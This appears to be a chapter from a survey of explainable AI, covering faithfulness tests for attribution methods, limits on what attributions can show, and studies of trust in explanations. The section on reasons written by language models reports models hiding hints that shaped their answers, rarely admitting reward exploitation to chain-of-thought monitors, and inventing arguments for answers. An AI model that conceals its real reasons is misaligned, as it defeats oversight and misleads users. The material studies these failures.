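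Maps made with the plain gradient, as in the original saliency maps, changed substantially in both tests. So did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broader regions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without learning from data. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird" even if the network cannot recognise birds.

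Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The bird remained visible in its maps after the researchers had scrambled many layers. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped matching the original almost immediately. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

Passing these tests does not show that a map is correct, because it can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Failing them is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes networks trained on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed clearly from those for a random network. The method's original failure may therefore have depended partly on the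 images, since a photograph with one prominent object gives a method little else to highlight.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from language models with random weights, then used a standard automatic method to label the features and score the labels. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents something the model learned, unless researchers also report the score for a random model.

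### Removing the important inputs

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant with a large debt, a low income and a missed payment a 0.90 probability of refusal. One explanation names only the debt as the reason, and another names only the income. An engineer can "remove" a fact by replacing it with the value for a typical approved applicant. Two common tests then give these results:

| | Explanation names the debt | Explanation names the income |
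|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal after removing the named fact | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Comprehensiveness: the fall from 0.90 (higher is better) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Probability of refusal after removing everything else | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Sufficiency: the fall from 0.90 (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The income explanation is more faithful by the first test and the debt explanation by the second. The tests can disagree because a low income has little effect on this model by itself but a large effect when combined with a missed payment. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between these two tests, and between each of them and a third called infidelity.

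Infidelity treats the scores in a feature attribution as predictions. It is the average value of:

(predicted change in output − actual change in output)²

In the earlier SHAP example, the scores for income and debt were −0.25 and −0.15. Removing income changed the output by 0.30, removing debt changed it by 0.20, and removing both changed it by 0.40. The errors are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, so the infidelity is about 0.0017 if each removal counts equally.

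Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these tests is correct for every case. "Income was the reason" could mean that the refusal depended on income, or that income alone was enough to cause it. An institution has to decide which of these it is claiming before it can test whether the claim is true.

The results also depend on what replaces a removed input. An engineer could cover part of a photograph with black, blur it or fill it with a plausible background. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice. A black square may also change the output simply because the network has never seen one. One remedy is to remove the supposedly important inputs from all the data and retrain the model, but this tests a different model from the one that made the decision.

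*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes another approach by designing the model for the test. It defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts, within a stated margin of error, what happens when someone removes or changes an input. The model must also have encountered that kind of change in training, for example by learning from text with some words hidden. Designing a model this way makes removal tests much more meaningful, but it does not help anyone who needs to explain an existing model.

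Researchers can also intervene on features inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 features with the effects of adjusting those features directly. The correlation was 0.26 for how much a feature mattered and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for the direction of its effect. In that setting, SHAP scores were modestly useful for choosing which features to investigate, but not for predicting the direction of their effects.

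### When methods disagree

An engineer who doubts an explanation might compare it with one from another method. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusal in another.

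The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. If one explanation's top three inputs are income, debt and age, and the other's are debt, income and occupation, their feature agreement is 2/3. Their rank agreement is zero, because no input has the same position in both lists.

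The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on four datasets:

- For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders.
- For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when both scored large patches of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

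In a separate online study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. Krishna and colleagues report that in 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to differences in what the methods calculate, such as whether they compare an applicant with the average person or with very similar people. They propose a ten-item checklist so that published attributions state these choices. Nor does agreement show that explanations match the model, since two methods may share the same weakness. Agreement can also be trained into a model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a model so that different methods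 agree about it more often.

### What feature attributions cannot show

Someone who sees that income had a negative score may assume that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. In the account of SHAP, this was called local accuracy.
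- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's score depends only on its own curve.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the inputs can vary continuously near the case in question, and that the average includes some cases further away. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near this case with a different pattern elsewhere, as most neural networks are.

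Suppose a lender's model has income as its only input and gives an applicant earning £22,000 a 0.10 probability of approval, compared with an average of 0.50. Completeness means the score for income must be 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. An extra £1,000 might raise the applicant's probability to 0.15 in one such model and lower it to 0.05 in another. Both models can have an average of 0.50 because they can differ at other incomes. Both give the applicant a score of −0.40, so the score doesn't show whether a pay rise would help.

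The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. For any score and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Suppose a user adopts a rule for deciding from the score whether a model has a certain behaviour. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Then:

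specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based only on these scores can guarantee a better combination. A score of −0.40 still correctly shows how this applicant compares with the average, but it does not show what would happen after a small change, which is what the applicant asked.

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were small by current standards, but the proof gives no reason to think larger,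 more flexible ones would be easier to explain.

The theorem leaves several options open. Attributions work for linear models, where each input has the same effect everywhere. The gradient correctly shows the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, people can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Counterfactual explanations also rely on querying the model directly.

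*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When two inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of overall importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and always place one input above the other. Income and the debt-to-income ratio are a typical pair. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another run on the same data an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the ratio, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

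The proposed solution is to train at least 25 models, average their importance scores and report a tie where the difference is too small to trust. This cuts reversals to below 1%. The method suits a researcher who wants to know what matters in the data, but it is less suitable for a refused applicant, because the refusal came from one particular model rather than the average of 25.

### Reasons written by language models

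A language model's reasons are sentences instead of scores, but researchers can test them in similar ways. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether inserting mistakes into a model's written reasoning, or paraphrasing it, changed the answer. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks.

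In a test published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or code that seemed to reveal the answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

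Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a person who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

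*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 project at Redwood Research, reran the Anthropic test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests because its newer models seemed to make little use of hints. In the rerun, those models still used hints, although less often when the hint was wrong. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those most likely to follow wrong hints, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

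All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. One possible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to address it in its reasoning. Models might also solve a question correctly on a second attempt without using the hint, which would make honest reasoning look unfaithful. Excluding questions that a model sometimes got right unaided reduced the gap to 19 points.

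The exact rates are uncertain, partly because they depend on which language model is used to check whether each text acknowledges the hint. On the same texts, DeepSeek-R1 was rated much less faithful with an older checking model than with a newer one. Results for the newest closed models are also not directly comparable with earlier results, because companies publish only summaries of those models' reasoning. The finding that models often leave out a hint that influenced their answer is much more certain than any particular percentage.

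Models that work as agents may find a hint in an email or a file instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's views, such as political leanings, before a question on a contested subject. They counted a chain of thought as faithful only if it contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to those views, because a mention of the user's politics doesn't show that they influenced the answer. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

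Most of these tests detect omitted reasons, such as an unmentioned hint, but not false ones. Suppose a language model refuses a loan because of the applicant's debt and postcode, but mentions only the debt. Its explanation is true but incomplete. If the model would have refused the same applicant with no debt, its claim that debt decided the matter is false. To detect a false reason, testers have to change the factor the model cites and see whether the decision changes.

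Studies have also found models giving false reasons for their answers. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models based their answers on superficial cues and then wrote arguments to support those answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that, even without a planted cue, models sometimes gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and defended it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often.

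All these tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they provide only indirect evidence about what happens inside it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead translate the model's internal activity into words at each step of its written reasoning, then train a classifier to detect where the translation and the reasoning diverge. The translation is itself an explanation, so its faithfulness also needs testing.

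### How much faithfulness a use requires

Explanations can match the model least closely when they are used to find faults. An engineer can treat an explanation as a lead and check it, for example by deleting the word "Posting" from a message and running the classifier again. Checking leads may prevent harm, even if some time is wasted on false ones. The explanation must still depend on the model, so a saliency map that only traces the outlines in a photograph is useless for this purpose. Normal-looking explanations also don't show that a model is sound.

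Similarly, a monitor reading a language model's reasoning can catch a plan to cheat even if the text omits many influences. But Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers trained models in settings where exploiting hints earned rewards, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Developers therefore need to measure how much a monitor would miss. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces 13 evaluations for this. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from its previous models.

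Explaining one decision requires more, because the applicant usually cannot check the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and names the largest. An applicant may read these as a list of things to fix. In the earlier loan example, debt accounted for 0.15 of the fall in the probability of approval, yet paying it all off would not have reversed the refusal. The lender can avoid such misunderstandings by testing the specific claim on the model that made the decision. If that was a language model, the lender should also vary facts that the written reasons never mention, such as the postcode.

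Certifying a system requires the most, because the claim covers cases that nobody has examined. An inspector might want to confirm that a model never uses postcode. A SHAP score of zero does not establish this, and an importance ranking may change the next time the lender retrains the model. Post-hoc explanations can also be manipulated, which is a serious problem when the company seeking approval supplies them. The inspector can check a readable model, such as Rudin's list of three rules, by reading it, but has to query a black box. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the number of queries needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with the number of inputs under examination. With a large model, an inspector can usually certify only that no fault appeared in the cases tested.

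## What people say drives their trust and safety concerns

In 1980, researchers at Stanford asked physicians what a computer program would have to do before they would accept its advice. One of the researchers was Shortliffe, who had designed MYCIN. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, report how 146 physicians rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Nine of the ratings were:

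| A program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
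| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Physicians could give perfect diagnosis a low rating and still care about accuracy, since no human consultant could meet that standard. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program as good as a human expert if it could also explain itself and was easy to work with. The questionnaire did not require physicians to choose between an explanation and a more accurate program.

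The sample of 146 physicians was narrow. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, taught by researchers who were building such programs. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated physicians nearby, of whom only 41% replied. Both groups probably contained a higher proportion of people interested in computers than the profession as a whole. Teach and Shortliffe are inconsistent about how much this matters. In a footnote they write that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country, but in their recommendations they see no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly. Physicians in private practice were less optimistic about the programs than academics but made similar demands of them, which supports the second view.

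### Models of trust

Researchers often break trust down into several judgements about whoever or whatever a person depends on. In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that people judge ability, benevolence and integrity. A customer is more likely to trust a bank adviser who seems to be competent, to want the customer to do well, and to keep to principles the customer accepts, such as honesty. A competent adviser who earns a commission on bad loans would fail on benevolence.

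In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See set out a similar model of trust in machines, based on performance, process and purpose. Performance is what a system does and how reliably. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is what the designers built the system to do, since a program has no goodwill towards its user.

An explanation is most directly about process. It can also change someone's view of performance, for example by exposing a mistake, but it may reveal nothing about purpose. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that the model rejected the application because of their existing debts. The applicant would still not know whether the lender designed the model to predict missed payments or to find the most profitable customers.

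Studies of trust often measure different things. In *Trust in Human–AI Collaboration in Finance*, a 2026 review, Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral narrowed 430 search results to 114 publications, sorted these into six groups and read the five most central works in each. In one group, trust resulted from good governance, such as clear accountability and decisions that an auditor can check. In another, it came from how warm and competent a chatbot seemed to customers. A finding that trust rose in one of these groups therefore may not apply to the other.

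Surveys were the most common method in the field. Of the five central works on explainable AI in finance, four were literature reviews and one was a survey. None was an experiment on whether explanations changed people's trust.

### What large surveys found

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. More people rated the systems' technical ability positively (65%) than their safety and ethics (52%). People were also more willing to trust AI in health care (52%) than in human resources (42%), which includes hiring.

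Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how strongly different attitudes predicted trust. A larger number means a stronger link:

| Attitude | Link with trust |
|---|---|
| Confidence in existing laws and in the organisations that develop and use AI | 0.62 |
| Expecting benefits from AI | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | 0.11 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 |

These figures cannot establish whether better laws would do more for trust than better explanations. People gave all the answers in one questionnaire, so we cannot tell which attitude caused which. Someone who already trusts AI may assume that the laws are good enough. Of the respondents, 43% considered existing laws and safeguards sufficient, but 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their country, so at least 26% considered the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any such law or policy. The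 "knowledge" in the table is also general familiarity with AI, which is different from having an explanation of a particular decision.

The survey listed eight measures that might make people more willing to trust a system. Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with seven of them, including monitoring for accuracy, a human who can override the system, and clarity about who is accountable. Third-party assurance had the least support, at 74%. The list did not include explanations of individual decisions. Respondents could agree with every measure, so the similar percentages are weak evidence of their priorities.

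National surveys also find strong support for rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation were in place, up from 62% in 2023. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* cites British surveys that link comfort to safeguards such as data security, human oversight and explanations for decisions. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that more than four in ten people across 33 countries thought AI could improve public services or cut their cost, but fewer were confident that governments would ensure fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight.

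The 47-country survey probably overstates trust somewhat. It took place online, and 51% of respondents had a university education. Graduates trusted AI more than other people did, and people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust it as people with low incomes. Opinions change quickly. In the 17 countries the researchers had surveyed before, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, while the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%.

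### Which concerns an explanation can ease

Explanations address opacity more directly than any other concern. People who cannot see how a system works find it hard to predict when it will fail. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, cite an experiment with a program that recommended jokes. People who found the program opaque avoided relying on it, even when they knew it made better recommendations than humans did.

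Bias arises when a model learns unfair patterns from past decisions. In the 47-country survey, 68% of people were concerned about bias or unfair treatment, the lowest figure for any of 13 risks, and 31% said they had experienced or observed it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that some people may not know that models can absorb bias from data. Bias such as the unequal error rates of COMPAS is also hard for people to detect from their own case. An explanation can help if it shows that the model used a suspicious input, such as citizenship in the Dutch benefits model.

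When responsibility is unclear, people doubt that anyone will correct a mistake. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccine allocation scheme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. A plain explanation would have undermined that excuse, but the institution would still have had to decide who was accountable.

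People also want a human to be able to review decisions. An explanation can show a reviewer where to look for a mistake, but someone still needs the job of reviewing decisions and the authority to change them. If a lender clearly explains a wrong refusal but gives the applicant nobody to appeal to, the applicant may reasonably trust the lender less than before.

People want an explanation more when the stakes of a decision are higher. Nussberger and colleagues asked 170 Americans how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 different uses, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median answer was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Answers did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision itself and AI that only advised a human.

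Users' expertise affects whether they notice an AI's mistakes. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 116 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals. Each came with a name, supposedly chosen by an AI, and a highlighted area that explained the choice. Only 19 of the names were correct. Some participants had studied entomology for at least a year, while the others knew little or nothing about it.

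Experienced participants who saw the wrong names before the correct ones trusted the system least overall. Those who saw the correct names first began with more trust and lowered it when the mistakes appeared. Novices tended to over-rely on the system because they could not recognise its mistakes. Every participant saw explanations, so the experiment does not measure how explanations affect trust. It does suggest that highlighting part of an insect does little to help someone who does not know what that part should look like.

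### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

Most surveys let people ask for both accuracy and explanations. Nussberger and colleagues also made people choose between the two, in seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. When the two did not conflict, people consistently valued explanations, and samples chosen to represent each country rated their importance at about 3.7 out of 5 on average. In another study, the rating fell only slightly as the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as a vaccine.

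Two of the studies then used a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In the larger study, 1,344 Americans leaned towards accuracy on average. High stakes and scarcity pushed them slightly further in that direction, although the same conditions had made people rate explanations as more important.

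This evidence for putting accuracy first is weaker than it may seem. The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so opinions varied widely. The choice was also unrealistic. A completely accurate system makes no mistakes, and revealing mistakes is one of the main reasons to want an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive. And as Rudin argued, people don't always have to choose, because a readable model is sometimes just as accurate as an opaque one.

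*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who deliberated for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in health care, but elsewhere they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

Jurors who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of decisions on people and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them, improve their future prospects, and find and correct bias. These reasons may account for the difference between fields. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, and doctors can often find out later whether it was right. A rejected job applicant may want to know what to improve, and people can disagree about what counts as a correct hiring decision. Thirty-six jurors are too few to estimate national opinion,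 but their reasons are more informative than a slider rating.

### What different groups want

*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles to help the German Aerospace Center design AI for pilots and air traffic controllers. It found that developers needed information about a model's internal operations, while end users needed information about its results and behaviour. Telling users about a system's limits and possible failures could increase their acceptance of it, so it may be a mistake for a company to hide its system's weaknesses to win trust.

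In 2019 Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed 10 clinicians from intensive care and emergency departments. The clinicians wanted to see which facts about a patient had led to a prediction, so that they could compare these with their own judgement and justify their decisions to others. That year, Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists about an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Besides reasons for each result, the pathologists wanted to know before using the tool what its strengths and weaknesses were, what its developers had designed it to do, and whether it tended to be strict or lenient in borderline cases.

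The pathologists were asking partly about performance and purpose, which a feature attribution for one patient does not explain. A short document with test results for different kinds of patients might have helped them more. Both studies were small, and the clinicians were discussing tools they did not yet use in their daily work.

There is less direct evidence about regulators. In the financial research that Mirabile and colleagues reviewed, regulators are reassured by explanations that make decisions auditable and help show that a firm treats customers fairly and obeys the law. This mostly reflects what researchers think regulators need.

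People subject to automated decisions may object to more than a lack of information. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people about imagined decisions, such as a refused loan or a missed promotion. One participant complained that the system was "reducing a human being to a percentage". Some thought it unfair to judge a person by statistics about other people. A faithful explanation could strengthen this objection by confirming that the system did that. But these participants had lost nothing, and someone actually refused a loan might care more about how to get one.

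### Asking for explanations and using them

People often answer survey questions about systems they have never used. In the Stanford survey, 46% of physicians had no experience with computers. Physicians' average rating across all 15 requirements rose from 0.44 before the course to 0.72 afterwards, although only half of the participants completed the second questionnaire. The order of the requirements stayed the same, which suggests that the wish for explanations was more than a first reaction to an unfamiliar machine.

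People who sincerely ask for explanations may still not read them. In the 47-country survey, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Employees who do not check an answer are unlikely to study an explanation of it.

Some people misunderstand the explanations they read. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two common explanation tools, one based on SHAP. They observed and interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the charts too readily. Loan applicants with no technical training would presumably find the charts even harder to interpret.

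Asking people to rate an explanation they have just seen does not solve this problem. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, cite an earlier review that found questionnaires in user studies mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. A clear and pleasant explanation could score well on all five without helping anyone notice a mistake. The FCA's credit experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

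## Whether explanations raise trust in experiments

Researchers have often assumed that people will trust a system more if it explains itself. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Sealy and colleagues (2020) trace this assumption to developers who wanted the public to accept their systems. Developers of early recommender systems could read and debug their own programs, so they needed explanations mainly to win over sceptical customers. In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, Lacave and Diez (2004) likewise call explanation one of the most important abilities an expert system should have "in order to be widely accepted". By 2006 researchers were designing "trust-inducing interfaces". Pallotta and colleagues later described how to raise people's trust enough to keep them from interfering with their home heating.

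Neither the developers of neural networks nor their customers could tell why the networks worked. DARPA's 2016 announcement of its XAI programme popularised the phrase "appropriate trust", which allows for explanations that make people trust a system less. Even so, many experiments have tested only whether explanations raised trust.

### Auditors and film-goers

Auditing is a good field for studying persuasion because auditors make important judgements that are hard to check. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace, a justification, and an account of its overall problem-solving strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications changed their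 attitudes most.

Ye and Johnson based the experiment on a theory of argument. In the best-known such theory, by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, a claim rests on data, a general rule connects the data to the claim, and further evidence backs up the rule. If a program concludes that a company has set aside too little money for bad debts, a trace might show that many invoices are 90 days overdue and that the program has a rule about such invoices. A justification would add that customers rarely pay invoices that old. MYCIN's traces left out this kind of backing, so students could not see the point of the tetracycline rule.

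The experiment had only 20 participants, so it is modest evidence that professionals find justifications more persuasive than traces. It cannot show that the auditors were right to be persuaded. Ye and Johnson expected the result to apply in other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgement and are hard to verify. People in those fields would also find it hardest to notice that a persuasive justification was wrong.

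In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the early experiments and predicted that well-justified explanations would increase trust. They also found that people use explanations when something looks odd, when they want to learn, or when they need specific knowledge to solve a problem. People tend not to use an explanation if getting it takes too much effort. An experiment that shows every participant an explanation may therefore overstate the effect the same explanation would have if people had to click a button to see it.

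Film recommendations are easier to study because more people are qualified to judge them. In 2000 Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl tested explanations on users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website. They showed 78 people 21 explanations for recommending a film, with its title hidden, and asked how likely each person would be to see it. The most persuasive explanation was a bar chart that grouped similar users' ratings into good, neutral and bad. The second most persuasive was a statement that MovieLens had been right 80% of the time, which gave no reason for recommending this film. Other explanations made people less willing to accept the recommendation.

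The winning chart is much like the one that led people to overestimate books in Bilgic and Mooney's experiment five years later. Herlocker and colleagues measured whether people would accept a recommendation, so a chart that made people overestimate films would still score well.

### Explanations that carry no information

An experiment from the 1970s suggests that even an empty reason can persuade people. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a library photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information, 93% agreed. With a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed. For 20 pages, though, the empty reason made no difference, and only the real one helped. People seem to have paid more attention to the reason when agreeing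 was more inconvenient.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. Trust was similar with real and empty explanations. With about ten people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Show me the evidence*, though not mainly to study empty explanations. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims with help from a language model. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open. One group also read the reasons for the verdict, and another read the reasons for the model's certainty. The control group's "explanation" only repeated what was already on the screen, for example that the system had judged the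 claim false with 31% certainty.

The control group rated this text 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, not far below the 5.12 and 4.98 that the other groups gave real explanations. But they reported using it in only 34% of their decisions, compared with about 60% for real explanations, and some complained about the lack of information. People could evidently tell that the text was uninformative, yet Warren and colleagues found no effect of explanation type on trust.

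One possible reason is that the documents made up for the missing explanations. In the control group, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The result might have been different if participants had had only the explanation, as a refused loan applicant usually does.

### Ninety studies combined

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for pooling results. They found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and a correlation of 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the number gives the share of the variation in trust that goes along with explainability:

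0.196² ≈ 0.04, or about 4%

The size of the effect is easier to picture as an experiment with two equal groups, only one of which sees explanations. The standard conversion gives the gap between the groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.392 / 0.981 ≈ 0.40

If trust scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw an explanation would report more trust than one who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but on the scale they use in the paper, correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak.

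The average also hides a lot of variation. Its 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.174 to 0.218, but that only shows how precisely the analysis estimates the average. About 78% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies and not from chance. The estimated variance of the true correlations, τ², is 0.009, so their standard deviation is about 0.095. If they too follow a bell curve, 95% of them should lie in this range:

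0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or about 0.01 to 0.38

A company that adds explanations to its product might therefore see almost no relationship with trust, or one nearly twice as strong as the average. Atf and Lewis did not test for moderators, the features of a study that are linked to stronger or weaker results. Their analysis therefore does not show whether counterfactuals work better than feature attributions, or whether doctors respond differently from shoppers.

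Atf and Lewis conclude that explanations increase trust, but their evidence is a correlation, which is weak support for a causal claim. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. If the same questionnaire asks how understandable a system is and how much someone trusts it, people who like the system will tend to give high marks for both, so the two answers would be correlated even if no explanation had affected anyone's trust.

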